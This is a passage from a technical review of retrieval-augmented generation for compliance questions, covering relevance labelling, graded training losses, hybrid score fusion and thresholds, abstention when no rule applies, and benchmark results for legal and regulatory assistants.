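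One of the errors they found shows how a wrong label can matter for compliance. The question asks how to deduct family health insurance premiums through a side business. The passage labelled relevant explains how the business must set up the insurance. Another passage, labelled irrelevant, says the deduction is not available for months in which an employer's subsidised plan covers the person or could do so. Training on the original labels lowers the relevance score of this condition, even though it can change the answer to "no".

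Deußer and colleagues had the same difficulty with the Abu Dhabi rules. They wrote a program to find hard negatives but didn't use them in the final training, because a passage close in meaning to the gold one was often a second valid answer. Hard negatives also lowered recall at 10 in their development runs. Instead, they used the other passages in each batch as negatives. This avoids many false labels, but it also trains the model less on distinguishing similar provisions.

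### Training on more than two levels

A developer can correct false negatives while keeping the labels binary. Thakur and colleagues relabeled the false negatives as positives and retrained a small embedding model. Its average nDCG rose from 0.508 to 0.515 on BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests from many fields, and from 0.117 to 0.138 on a separate test of legal texts.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to mark an average of 6.5 positives per MS MARCO question and compared several ways of training on them. The most reliable one compares every positive with every negative:

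$$\mathcal{L}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i}\sum_{j}e^{s_j^- - s_i^+}\Big)$$

With one positive, this loss is the same as the ordinary contrastive loss. With several, it pushes hardest on the positives with the lowest scores. Its average BEIR score was 39.49 out of 100, only slightly higher than the 39.25 from training on one of the new positives.

Tsirigotis, Adlakha and colleagues (2025), in *BiXSE*, use graded labels directly. A language model grades how relevant a passage is, and the program rescales the grade to a target *z* between 0 and 1. The loss for one passage is

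$$\mathcal{L}=-z\log\sigma(s)-(1-z)\log\sigma(-s)$$

where σ converts the score *s* into a number between 0 and 1. Each passage now has its own target. If the four passages in the example have grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0 out of 3, the targets are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The table compares the pushes on their scores, with a plus sign for upwards.

| Passage | Score | One positive | Annex also marked positive | Graded targets |
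|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27(1) | 2 | +0.44 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Annex III, point 2 | 1 | −0.21 | +0.44 | −0.06 |
| Article 27(3) | 1 | −0.21 | −0.54 | −0.40 |
| Article 50 | −1 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.27 |

Under the graded loss, the annex's score would settle at 0.69 and Article 27(3)'s at −0.69. This works only if someone has graded the annex for this question. Tsirigotis and colleagues give a target of 0 to every passage that enters the batch from another question, so an ungraded annex would still count as irrelevant.

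Five models were trained with each loss on the same data. The graded loss raised their BEIR scores by 0.2 to 4.4 points out of 100 and their scores on a test with graded human judgments by 0.4 to 5.4 points.

An experiment in *Beyond Contrastive Learning* (2025) shows that some of the benefit of training on graded relevance comes from the new loss function rather than the grades. A language model wrote four passages for each MS MARCO question, ranging from perfectly relevant to irrelevant. A retriever trained on these passages with the contrastive loss scored 36.8 on BEIR. A loss that penalises mistakes more when the grades are further apart raised the score to 43.2, or to 40.5 with only two grades. The extra grades account for 2.7 of the 6.4 points gained.

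These gains are moderate, and none of the experiments tested graded training on compliance questions. It could help more there, because rulebooks contain many partly relevant provisions, or less, because a grader who reads one provision at a time may miss why it matters.

### What the tests count

Recall at *k* and mean reciprocal rank need only a list of the right, or "gold", passages. *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (2024) describes a shared task on ObliQA whose organisers ranked retrievers by recall at 10 and by mean average precision, which rewards placing gold passages early. A retriever gets no credit for finding an exception that nobody marked, and its score falls if the exception displaces a gold passage. nDCG can take grades of relevance into account, but Deußer and colleagues computed it from the same gold passages.

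Sparse labels can therefore hide an improvement. In *Beyond Contrastive Learning*, the graded training raised nDCG by about 10 points on MS MARCO's test questions, most of which have one marked passage, and by 14 to 15 points on two smaller sets with many more judgments per question. The gain on MS MARCO was probably smaller because the improved retriever ranked relevant but unmarked passages above the marked one.

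### The cut before the prompt

The last division happens when the program selects passages for the generator. If a top-*k* rule keeps ten passages, the eleventh is left out even if its score almost equals the tenth's. Deußer and colleagues take the ten passages with the highest combined scores, drop those below 0.7, and end the list where the score falls by more than 0.2 from one passage to the next, but they always keep at least one passage.

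They used this filter because their measure of answer quality checks whether the answer covers every obligation in the passages supplied. A weakly relevant passage adds obligations that the answer should not have to mention.

A small difference in score can decide whether the program keeps a provision. Suppose the best cosine for the gas-supply question is 0.80, and Annex III, point 2, has a cosine of 0.68 and shares no words with the question. With their weights, its combined score is 0.68 and the program drops it. If one shared word gave it a BM25 score of 3, compared with 20 for the best passage, its combined score would be 0.71 and the program would keep it.

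The generator usually doesn't receive the retriever's similarity scores. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes the retriever's output as a set of passages and "potentially their similarity scores", but the generator's input as the question and the passages. The generator then receives a passage that barely passed the threshold in the same form as the best match.

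The original RAG design did use the scores. As *RE-RAG* (2024) explains, it computed the probability of an answer from each passage separately and then combined the results. The retriever's scores served as weights:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid q)=\sum_j P(d_j\mid q)\,P(\text{answer}\mid q,d_j)$$

*RE-RAG* adds a separate model to estimate how relevant each passage is. The generator processes one passage at a time, so it would never process Article 27(1) and Annex III together when answering a compliance question. Putting all the passages in a single prompt solves that problem but normally discards the relevance weights.

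Other systems use the scores to choose among more than two actions. Corrective RAG, which *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) reproduces, scores each passage from −1 to 1. In one test, it kept the retrieved text if any passage scored above 0.59 and replaced it with web search results if all passages scored below −0.99. Otherwise, it used both.

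### The case for binary relevance

Binary labels take little effort to collect. The MS MARCO ticks were a by-product of writing answers, and Wullach, Shapira and Cohen (2026), in *The Overlooked Role of Graded Relevance Thresholds in Multilingual Dense Retrieval*, name simplicity and scale as the main reasons developers still use two levels for training. Language models have made grades much easier to produce, but a compliance team that needs lawyers to check its labels still has to ration their time. For the gas-supply question, a lawyer who marks all six provisions as relevant provides most of the information the retriever needs. Grades on an incomplete list would be less useful, because the main fault of the existing labels is that they omit provisions.

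It is less clear that binary labels are more consistent. Wullach and colleagues had two language models grade the same passages from 0 to 3, and the models differed mainly in how they used grades 2 and 3. Much of that disagreement disappears if a developer counts both grades as relevant, but all of it remains if only a 3 counts. Wullach and colleagues also cite research in which forcing a yes-or-no choice made judgments of borderline passages less consistent. The annex is a borderline passage because its relevance is clear only when it is read alongside Article 27(1).

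The choice of cut-off also affects the retriever. Wullach and colleagues found that training on a broad definition of relevance worked better for Finnish and Arabic, while a strict definition worked better for languages with more training text. With a poorly chosen cut-off, the retriever often did worse than before the extra training.

Another defence is that binary labels still produce a ranked list, and a pipeline only needs the right passages near the top. This is a good argument when one provision answers the question, as in most of ObliQA, or when all six provisions for the gas-supply question rank above the cut. But if the annex ranks twelfth and the program passes on only the first ten passages, the annex is left out even if those ten are in the correct order.

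A capable generator can also judge the passages it receives and ignore Article 27(3), for example, but it cannot use a passage it never receives. If the annex is missing, only a pipeline that searches again can still retrieve it. This supports a generous cut, although irrelevant passages can sometimes mislead a generator so badly that it would have answered better without any retrieval.

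## Why does the search step return passages even when none applies?

The risk from irrelevant passages is greatest when nothing in the corpus answers the question. In that case, an empty search result would let the program decline to answer, try another search or refer the question to a person. By default, though, a vector search returns passages even when none applies, and later steps can remove the evidence that the match was poor.

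### The nearest passages always exist

Microsoft's documentation page *Create a vector query in Azure AI Search* explains that a vector search always returns *k* results if the index holds that many documents, even for off-topic or nonsensical queries.

Suppose a financial firm asks the Abu Dhabi system whether its staff canteen needs a food hygiene licence, and no rule in the corpus covers this. Ten passages are still nearer to the question than all the others, so the retriever returns them. They are probably about licences for financial services.

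Restricting the search can make this worse, for example when a compliance team limits it to one country's rules or a single year. Elastic's Elasticsearch guide *Build approximate kNN search queries* warns that a filter can exclude every relevant document. The search then returns the nearest irrelevant ones.

Word matching with BM25 can return no passages, but this rarely happens with questions written in full sentences. The canteen question, for example, shares the words "staff" and "licence" with many financial rules.

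A low similarity score could still indicate a poor match, but good and poor matches can have nearly the same score. Microsoft's page shows three sample results for a query about which Azure services support full-text search. Azure Search scores 0.800, Application Insights, which monitors software, scores 0.789, and Media Services, which handles video, scores 0.787. A minimum score of 0.8 would keep only Azure Search, the right service, which exceeds that minimum by less than 0.001.

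### How combining scores hides a poor match

Hybrid retrieval often discards even this evidence when it merges the results of the vector and word searches. The table below uses invented scores for two questions with three passages each. One provision answers the first question, and no rule covers the second. The last three columns show the weighted sum that Deußer and colleagues use, the same sum with min-max normalisation, and reciprocal rank fusion.

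| Question | Cosine | BM25 | Divided by the highest | Min-max | Rank fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 0.82 | 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0328 |
| Answerable | 0.55 | 6 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.0323 |
| Answerable | 0.40 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.0317 |
| Not covered | 0.31 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0328 |
| Not covered | 0.29 | 1.8 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.0323 |
| Not covered | 0.28 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.0317 |

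The best original cosine score is 0.82 for one question and 0.31 for the other. After any of the three calculations, the best passage has the same score for both.

Deußer and colleagues then apply a filter that drops passages scoring below 0.7 and ends the list if the score falls by 0.2 from one passage to the next. Only one passage remains for the answerable question, because the second scores 0.62. All three remain for the question that no rule covers, because the lowest scores 0.87 and the largest fall is 0.07. The generator therefore receives more passages for the unanswerable question.

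Other numbers would not change the basic problem. The passage with the highest cosine always gets 0.8 from the vector search, and its BM25 score can only add to this:

$$s_{\text{hybrid}}=0.8\times 1+0.2\times\frac{s_{\text{BM25}}}{\max s_{\text{BM25}}}\geq 0.8$$

For any question, at least one passage scores 0.8 or more if the highest cosine is positive and no BM25 score is negative, which is normally the case. A cutoff of 0.7 then can't reject every passage, so the separate rule that keeps at least one is redundant.

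The filter compares each passage with the best one. It keeps a passage that shares no words with the question if the passage's cosine is at least 87.5% of the highest. This cutoff is 0.72 for the answerable question and 0.27 for the other, so the filter is most lenient when every passage matches poorly.

Raising the cutoff would not help. A cutoff above 0.8 could reject every passage, but only when the vector search and the word search disagree about the best one. In the earlier gas-supply example, the annex that decides the answer had a combined score of 0.92, so a cutoff of 0.95 would remove it. The same cutoff would keep the best passage for the question that the documents don't cover, which scored 1.00.

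The filter suits its original purpose of removing weakly relevant passages. Deußer and colleagues' test could not reveal that the search step returns passages even when none applies, because every question in the test had a passage that applied.

Min-max normalisation also gives the best passage the top score, however low its original score. In Elastic's *Hybrid search revisited*, the best BM25 scores for two example queries are 100 and 0.63, and both become 1.00. Elastic presents this as an advantage because a fixed range makes it easier to choose weights for the two searches being combined. It says the new scores show importance relative to the query rather than absolute importance.

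Min-max normalization can also exaggerate a small difference between scores. In *Scoring issue using "minmax" Normalizer in Linear Retriever*, a user on Elastic's forum describes two documents whose scores of 91 and 90 became 1 and almost 0. If those were the BM25 scores of a rule and its exception, the exception would lose nearly all its credit for matching the query's words.

Elastic's *Linear retriever* lists a further option, L2 normalisation, which divides each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores. It too uses only the results for the current question. Halving every score for a question would not change the output of any of these rescaling methods.

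With reciprocal rank fusion, a passage ranked first in both lists scores 0.0328, whether it is an exact match or only the least bad one. Microsoft's *Relevance scoring in hybrid search using Reciprocal Rank Fusion (RRF)* states that the highest possible score depends on how many searches the program combines.

A minimum score works badly on this scale. A passage ranked 60th in both lists scores 0.0167, slightly more than the 0.0164 for a passage ranked first in one list and missing from the other. Microsoft advises against minimum scores for hybrid searches because the range is small and volatile.

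Developers can work around this in Azure with a debugging option that returns the separate scores from before fusion, or with an optional reranker that adds its own score from 0 to 4. A cross-encoder's score depends only on the question and one passage, so it does not rise when the other passages are less relevant. A 2 from such a model means "probably relevant" only if its scores are calibrated that way.

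### Keeping a minimum number of results

Some pipelines have an explicit rule that they always return something. The graph database company FalkorDB offers a RAG toolkit that extracts facts from documents, such as who works for which company, and retrieves them alongside passages. According to FalkorDB's *Reliability and Grounding*, the toolkit's filter drops facts with a similarity below 0.25 but always keeps the best three, even if they score lower. FalkorDB gives this as the reason why "a threshold alone is not an abstention mechanism".

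The vector search returns the 15 most similar passages and sets no minimum similarity, so a database with documents in it returns something for almost any question. FalkorDB's *Reducing LLM Hallucinations* notes that a check that just counts the results would catch only an empty database, a failed import or a search error. Such a check can miss even a serious fault like the one in earlier releases, which ranked the least similar results first, because the search still returns a full list.

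FalkorDB supplies code for a stricter check, which counts the search results that score at least 0.35. If there are fewer than two, the program returns a refusal without calling the generator.

The toolkit's default search returns no scores, so developers must add a reranker to get any. The reranker scores a whole section of results as one text, so a section with one good passage among many poor ones gets a low score. With a threshold that works for single passages, the program would refuse to answer too often. The default search can also return a hint about the form of the answer, which the program must not count because it contains no evidence.

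The check also changes the cost. An ordinary answer takes two calls to a language model, one to extract keywords for the search and one to write the answer. With the check, a refusal takes one call and an answer takes three, because the toolkit repeats the search. If *K* is the cost of extracting keywords, *G* the cost of writing an answer and *u* the share of questions refused, the check saves money when

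$$u\,G>(1-u)\,K$$

If writing an answer costs nine times as much as extracting keywords, the check saves money once it rejects more than 10% of questions. A compliance team might accept the extra cost even if the check rejects far fewer, since acting on a wrong answer can cost far more than a few model calls.

### Search products that can return nothing

Most of the products in the table below let a developer set a minimum score. In an example from Elastic, an image search accepts only PNG files within a distance of 36 from the query. The collection's only PNG file is at a distance of 41.4, so the search returns no hits.

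A threshold is more useful before fusion, while the scores still have their original scale. Azure applies its threshold then, although Microsoft still labels the feature a preview. Microsoft's *KnownVectorThresholdKind enum* lists two kinds of threshold, one on the raw similarity and one on the search score that Azure derives from it.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also filters by vector similarity in its AI Search service, but according to its *Result controls*, the score in the response is the fused one. A developer who chose a threshold from those scores would be using the wrong scale.

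In Elasticsearch, a threshold's effect depends on where the developer puts it. Elastic's *Retrievers* explains that a minimum score on a combined search applies after normalisation or rank fusion, where it has the same weakness as the Abu Dhabi filter. The developer can instead set separate minimums for the vector search and the word search. Both are necessary because, if only the vector search has a minimum, the canteen question can still bring up a financial rule through the word "licence", and rank fusion gives that rule full credit for ranking first in the word search.

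The same number can also mean different things within one product. Elasticsearch turns a cosine *c* into a search score of (1 + *c*)/2, so a cosine of 0.31 becomes 0.655. It would pass a minimum of 0.6 that the developer had intended for cosines. The engine converts reranker scores as well. Elastic's *Retrievers* gives the formula, where *r* is the reranker's original score:

$$s=\max(r,0)+\min(e^{r},1)$$

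An original score of −2 becomes 0.14, and a score of 3 becomes 4. Elastic's examples use a minimum score of 0.5, which admits passages with original scores as low as −0.69.

Two other vendors describe simpler settings. Google Cloud's *Filter searches by document-level relevance* covers thresholds for keyword and similarity searches. Actian's *Score threshold search* explains that, without a threshold, its vector database returns results up to the limit, however irrelevant they are.

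| Product | What a minimum score applies to | Effect when every match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Search | Vector results, before fusion | The vector search can return nothing |
| Elasticsearch | Each search, the combined score or the reranker's score | Can return nothing, but a minimum on normalised scores may not achieve this |
| Cloudflare AI Search | Vector similarity, not the fused score | Excludes every passage below the minimum |
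| Google Cloud | Keyword or similarity results | A high minimum reduces the number of documents |
| Actian VectorAI DB | Similarity | Can return nothing |
| FalkorDB's toolkit | Extracted facts, but not passages | Keeps the best three facts and up to 15 passages |

Developers can therefore build a pipeline that returns nothing, but they usually have to choose the threshold themselves. The Carolina Guide, for example, is a RAG system that refuses to answer when similarity is below 0.15. A threshold high enough to exclude financial licences from the results for the canteen question might also exclude a needed provision with unusual wording, such as Annex III in the gas-supply question.

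An empty result can trigger further searching. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied the Danish National Encyclopedia's question-answering system, which searches about 240,000 articles and declines to answer when it finds no documents. Its hybrid search found nothing for 27.8% of 1,000 real queries. A plain top-ten search would have returned ten results for every query, so the system must discard weak matches before it checks for documents.

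Hussain and Nielbo tested a sequence of searches, each requiring more computation than the last. If the first, a hybrid search, finds nothing, a language model adds related terms to the query and the program searches again. If that also fails, the program uses a method called HyDE, in which the model writes an imaginary answer and the program looks for passages that resemble it. The system declines to answer only if all three searches fail.

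The researchers rated the answers from 1 to 5 and gave every unanswered query a 1. The sequence averaged 4.08, compared with 3.94 for using HyDE on every query, and took 32% less time. They also tried four kinds of model that choose a search method from the wording of the query, but none performed nearly as well as the sequence. Whether a query needs a search that uses more computation depends on what the corpus contains, and that is clear only after a first search.

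A compliance system could copy this design if it changed the stopping rule and the use of HyDE. The sequence stops as soon as it finds one document. That suits an encyclopedia, where one article often answers the query, but finding one provision does not mean the other five have been retrieved. HyDE is risky when no rule exists. If asked about the canteen, the model might invent a plausible hygiene rule, and the search would then return the passages that most resemble it. Giving every unanswered query the lowest rating hides this risk because it counts a justified refusal as a failure.

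### Leaving the refusal to the prompt

If the search always returns something, the generation step is the only place to catch that none of it applies. FalkorDB's default prompt includes an instruction to say briefly when the retrieved text is insufficient, but according to the manual, "a model may ignore" this instruction. The toolkit does not flag answers that lack evidence and has no threshold for blocking them.

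Other instructions in the prompt can make a refusal less likely. Deußer and colleagues prompted the generator to include every obligation in the passages. If the filter passed on three financial rules for the canteen question, a generator that followed this instruction would list the obligations in all three.

The researchers tried to teach their models when not to answer. One version of the prompt contained three worked examples, including a correct response to a question that the passages did not answer. They also trained some generators on 150 to 200 examples per corpus, about 30% of which contained only irrelevant passages. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training answers and was instructed to say explicitly when the documents did not settle the question.

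Their main measure of answer quality cannot show whether this worked. It combines the support that the passages give the answer (*E*), the degree to which they contradict it (*C*) and the share of their obligations that it covers (*O*):

$$\text{score}=\frac{E-C+O+1}{3}$$

A refusal that has no support in the passages, contradicts nothing and covers no obligations scores 0.33. The models tested scored between 0.59 and 0.74 with the basic prompt, so a developer who selected models by this measure would favour those that always answer.

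Relying on a prompt instruction to make the model refuse also gives the operator less control. With a threshold on the original scores, a compliance team can raise the minimum from 0.35 to 0.40, rerun old questions and see which answers disappear. If the team rewords a prompt instead, it can't predict whether the model will refuse more or less often. Rescaling the scores also removes information that would help in a later review. A logged best cosine of 0.31 suggests that the search found nothing close, while the same result rescaled to 1.00 suggests a perfect match.

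Refusals are also hard to count when the model words them itself. FalkorDB recommends using a fixed refusal sentence that a program can recognise in the logs and tracking how often it appears. A rate near zero usually means the check is too loose, and a sudden rise usually means something went wrong when the system imported its documents.

The prompt is still useful because a generator can detect some problems that a similarity score misses. For example, Article 27(3) would probably pass any reasonable threshold for the gas-supply question, but it doesn't help answer it. FalkorDB therefore suggests combining a score check before generation with a prompt that requires an exact refusal code when the retrieved text doesn't contain the answer.

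## How well do these systems answer compliance questions?

The best current systems get about nine in ten answers fully right on questions about a single law that need only one or two provisions. When a question needs around six provisions from several documents, the best retriever in a Korean test found all of them only one time in ten. The results also depend heavily on the scoring method. One score designed for regulatory answers barely differs between answers written using the rules and answers written without them.

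### Commercial legal tools in 2024

By early 2024, legal publishers were promising that retrieval would stop their AI research tools from making things up. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested such promises with more than 200 questions about US law. The researchers registered the questions in advance so they could not adjust the test to fit the results. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

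The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer or gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI relied on a standard for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. The old ruling and its replacement deal with the same subject in similar words, so text similarity is a poor way to pick out the newer one. Magesh and colleagues also warn that a general rule may appear so often in a model's training data that the model applies it even when the retrieved text contains the relevant exception. The percentages describe products from mid-2024, and the models behind such tools have improved greatly since then.

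### Finding one provision and finding them all

Ju and Lee built a test, RegOps-Bench, from Korean rules on publicly funded research. It has 231 questions about 12 documents. A government funding agency had published 56 of the questions, and a language model wrote the other 175 as variations on them. Ju and Lee sorted the questions into four levels. Level 1 is a simple lookup, and level 2 adds a condition or a second provision. Level 3 usually involves several documents or at least four provisions. Level 4 always combines a condition with a further complication, such as a second document or a sanction.

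The table compares a plain vector search with RefWalk, Ju and Lee's own system. "Recall" is recall at 10. "All found" is full evidence coverage, the share of questions whose first ten results include every needed provision.

| Level | Questions | Provisions needed, average | Vector search: recall | Vector search: all found | RefWalk: recall | RefWalk: all found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 1.31 | 86.5% | 85.4% | 90.6% | 89.6% |
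| 2 | 81 | 2.19 | 64.0% | 48.1% | 73.3% | 59.3% |
| 3 | 45 | 5.69 | 35.2% | 13.3% | 44.0% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 57 | 6.11 | 35.0% | 5.3% | 43.4% | 10.5% |
| All | 231 | 3.65 | 55.9% | 38.5% | 63.8% | 45.9% |

On level 4, the vector search found about a third of the needed provisions, but it found all of them for only 3 of the 57 questions. Adding a reranker hardly helped, raising recall over all levels to 57.9% and full evidence coverage to 39.0%.

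Full evidence coverage falls faster than recall because each additional provision is another chance to miss one. If a retriever finds each of *m* provisions with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{all found})=p^m$$

If a system finds each relevant provision with probability *p* = 0.9, independently of the others, it finds both of two provisions 81% of the time and all of six 53% of the time. To find all six 90% of the time, it would need a *p* of about 0.983.

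The measured level 4 result is 5.3%, higher than the 0.2% this formula predicts with *p* = 0.35 and six provisions. Some level 4 questions need fewer than six provisions. The provisions for one question also tend to share a subject, so a search often finds or misses them together. This helps little when a question also needs a provision on a different subject, such as Annex III, point 2, in the gas-supply question.

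Full evidence coverage on this test may be slightly too strict. Four practitioners reviewed the expected provisions for 60 questions. No two of them agreed that a provision was missing from any question, but at least two agreed that one was unnecessary for 20% of the questions. A retriever that misses an unnecessary provision still fails the question. The agency's own questions are also simpler than the generated ones, needing an average of 2.21 provisions compared with 4.1.

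Ju and Lee ran the same retrievers on 100 questions about HIPAA, the US health privacy rules, and each had a recall between 90% and 100%. BM25 reached 94%, compared with 34.8% on the Korean rules. The HIPAA rules in this set have a flat structure, and one rule is usually enough to answer a question, so retrievers rarely have to follow cross-references. Because the scores are all so close to the maximum, they can't show which retriever would work better on a layered rulebook. The written answers still varied a lot, and the graph-based system LightRAG found every needed HIPAA rule but had the lowest scores for citing the right ones.

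### Following citations from rule to rule

RefWalk starts from a map of the citations in the rules, which a program builds by looking for fixed phrases. For example, if an article of an act leaves details to be settled "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree", the program links it to the matching article of the decree. This takes no calls to a language model, so an operator can rebuild the map with little computation when the rules change.

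In one of Ju and Lee's examples, the question is whether buying a GPU for 30 million won or more requires prior approval. A language model first extracts the topic (prior approval for equipment) and the conditions, such as the price and the timing. A vector search then fetches 50 candidates. The program takes up to ten of them and adds the articles one citation away. It multiplies the added articles' scores by 0.7 because they are indirect evidence.

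A cross-encoder ranks the candidates three times, using the original question, the topic with its conditions, and a combination of both. The final score depends only on an article's best rank:

$$s=\max_v\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_v}$$

Suppose one article ranks 1st for the topic and 40th in the other two lists, while another ranks 10th in all three. Reciprocal rank fusion adds the three fractions and puts the second article ahead, by 0.0429 to 0.0364. RefWalk puts the first ahead, by 0.0164 to 0.0143. This helps with exceptions that match the legal topic but not the user's wording. Overall recall was only slightly higher, at 63.8% compared with 62.9% for rank fusion, and the gain came from level 3. Finally, the program multiplies the scores of passages from the practitioners' manual by 0.7, so acts and decrees usually rank above them.

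Citation links account for most of the improvement in full evidence coverage. Adding them to vector search with reranking raised coverage from 39.0% to 43.3%, and the other parts of RefWalk raised it to 45.9%. RefWalk's search takes 4.2 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for the fastest system, but writing the answer takes longer than either search.

The same approach could work for the gas-supply question because Article 27(1) cites Annex III by number, but the first search would still have to rank Article 27(1) among the ten articles whose links the program follows. Ju and Lee warn that the method relies on the uniform citation style of Korean regulations and would need adapting for less regular texts, such as case law.

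RefWalk also makes the generator fill in a form that names each rule, puts the claims drawn from it underneath, and ends with a final answer. A typical generator writes its answer first and lists its citations at the end. In one example, a research institute asks whether it needs approval to change the budget of a project with a foreign partner, and whether it still needs approval if a fall in the foreign currency causes a shortfall. The form lists the two articles that require approval and, under them, the exception for changes caused only by exchange rates.

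With Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open model, the form raised citation precision (the share of cited articles that belonged in the answer) from 57.0% to 68.0%, but lowered citation recall (the share of expected articles that the answer cited) from 56.3% to 53.6%. Ju and Lee accept this loss because they consider a false citation more dangerous than a missing one. That is debatable for compliance questions, because a reader can look up a wrong citation and reject it but cannot tell from the answer that the model left out an exception.

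### The AI Act challenge

Virgolin and colleagues used their 110 questions for a public challenge. They contacted about 50 companies, university labs and individuals, and five each entered an assistant built for the purpose. The entrants did not see the questions beforehand. The three baselines were GPT-5.5 with web search, an unnamed model with built-in search, and GPT-5.5 with simple retrieval of five passages.

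For each question, the researchers wrote up to five criteria that a correct answer must meet, and GPT-5.4 judged the answers against them. A program checked the references. In the table, "fully correct" means an answer met every criterion. The next two columns give the share of expected references that the systems cited, first by article or annex alone and then by the exact paragraph or point. The score in the last column falls as a system cites more references that the researchers did not expect.

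| System | Fully correct | Right article | Right paragraph | Few extra references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 98.8% | 95.7% | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.5 with simple retrieval | 89.4% | 98.5% | 90.5% | 53.2 |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 95.4% | 93.9% | 83.4 |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 99.1% | 89.7% | 52.3 |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 92.4% | 70.8% | 50.9 |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 81.0% | 67.7% | 41.1 |
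| Unnamed model with built-in search | 70.9% | 83.0% | 53.6% | 48.9 |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7% | 87.5% | 66.0% | 68.2 |

GPT-5.5 with simple retrieval came within about one question of the best result for fully correct answers and clearly beat three of the five specialised assistants. The two best specialised assistants were better at citing the exact paragraph. Pharos Labs also cited far fewer unexpected references than GPT-5.5, which cited roughly one for every expected reference. Citing fewer of these helped Pharos Labs get the highest overall score, which combines correctness with brevity, tone and speed.

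Several features of the test favour simple retrieval. The corpus is one law, and most questions need only one or two provisions, so five passages are often enough. GPT-5.5's training data may also have included the Act. Virgolin and colleagues did not run the model without retrieval or web search, so their results don't show how much the five passages contributed.

In a second round, each question came at the end of a longer conversation. After each answer, a simulated user said it might contain hallucinations and asked again. The simple system still got 89.1% fully correct, and the unnamed model with built-in search improved from 70.9% to 76.7%.

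On the gas-supply question, 15 of the 16 answers from eight systems in two rounds missed at least one expected reference. GPT-5.4 judged each answer three times, and 39 of the 48 judgments were failures, which the researchers attribute to missing duties of providers and deployers in Articles 16 and 26. In the first round, Pharos Labs cited Article 25(1), as well as Article 27(1) and Annex III, point 2, which settle the question about the impact assessment. It left out Articles 6(2), 16 and 26, so a contractor reading the answer would have the sources for the exemption but not for all of the contractor's remaining duties.

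Needing several things at once also affects the answers. Systems failed individual criteria at almost the same rate on easy questions (13.0%) and hard ones (12.6%). However, hard questions have an average of 3.7 criteria, compared with 1.8 for easy ones, and 30.8% of answers to hard questions failed at least one criterion, compared with 16.6% for easy questions. After the researchers controlled for the number of criteria, difficulty no longer had a significant effect on correctness.

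### When "not necessarily" counts as wrong

The two questions with the most failures ask whether an AI system is high-risk if it only organises information, or only detects patterns in decisions, for a use listed in Annex III. The criteria require a clear "no" and explicitly mark "not necessarily" as wrong. GPT-5.4 failed 45 of the 48 judgments on one question and 43 of 48 on the other.

"Not necessarily" may be the better legal answer. The Act exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk class if they perform a narrow task, but not if they profile people, a limit that Virgolin and colleagues include in the scripted conversation for their second round. A system that organises information for profiling would remain high-risk, and neither question rules out profiling. The researchers acknowledge that these failures may partly reflect the annotator's preference for a decisive answer.

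The payment-confirmation question has a similar criterion, which requires the answer to treat the use as clearly not high-risk. GPT-5.5 with simple retrieval lost the point by writing that the use would not normally be high-risk unless it fell into a high-risk category. The best systems failed about 12 of the 110 questions, so two or three such criteria could account for a noticeable share of their failures. Tuning an assistant to this test would also train it to leave out conditions, which is bad for compliance work.

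The scoring can also be too lenient, because an answer that meets every criterion gets full marks even if it adds a false statement. Virgolin and colleagues did not check whether the retrieved text supported the answers, because they worried that asking entrants to reveal how their retrieval works would discourage them. GPT-5.4's judgments seem reliable, since a human reviewer agreed with all 50 in a sample. But GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, and a judge may favour related models.

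The German company regenold paid for the challenge, and all three researchers are affiliated with the company. It has a commercial interest in the attention the challenge brings and in the conclusion that buyers should test regulatory assistants before adopting them. The researchers published the questions and the scoring code, so others can check the results.

### Does the search or the writing cause the errors?

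Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, attribute most of the difference between legal RAG systems to retrieval. Their corpus is a guide to criminal charges in the Australian state of Victoria, split into 4,876 passages. They wrote 100 questions, each meant to be answered by one particular passage, and avoided that passage's wording. They combined three embedding models with two generators.

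| Embedding model | Found the marked passage | Correct with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% | 93% |
| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% | 76% |
| Google Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% | 73% |

Switching the embedding model changed the share of correct answers by up to 20 percentage points, while switching the generator changed it by one or two. Poor retrieval also led to more unsupported answers. The retrieved passages did not support 3% of GPT-5.2's answers with Kanon 2, compared with 13% and 18% with the other two embedding models.

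Butler and Butler founded Isaacus, the company that makes Kanon 2 and sponsored the benchmark. They disclose this and have published their data and code. The comparison covers only two generators, both leading models of similar ability, so it does not show how a small model on a firm's own computers would perform.

The marked passage was not always necessary for a correct answer. With OpenAI's embedding model, the search found it for 52 questions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77 correctly. At least 25 of the correct answers must therefore have come from another passage or from the model's training.

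Ju and Lee tested the influence of retrieval more directly by giving the generator exactly the right articles. They measured the answers with claim F1. A language model splits an answer into separate claims and compares them with the claims in a reference answer, giving half credit for partial matches. Precision *P* is the share of the answer's claims that match, and recall *R* is the share of the reference claims that the answer covers. F1 combines them:

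$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

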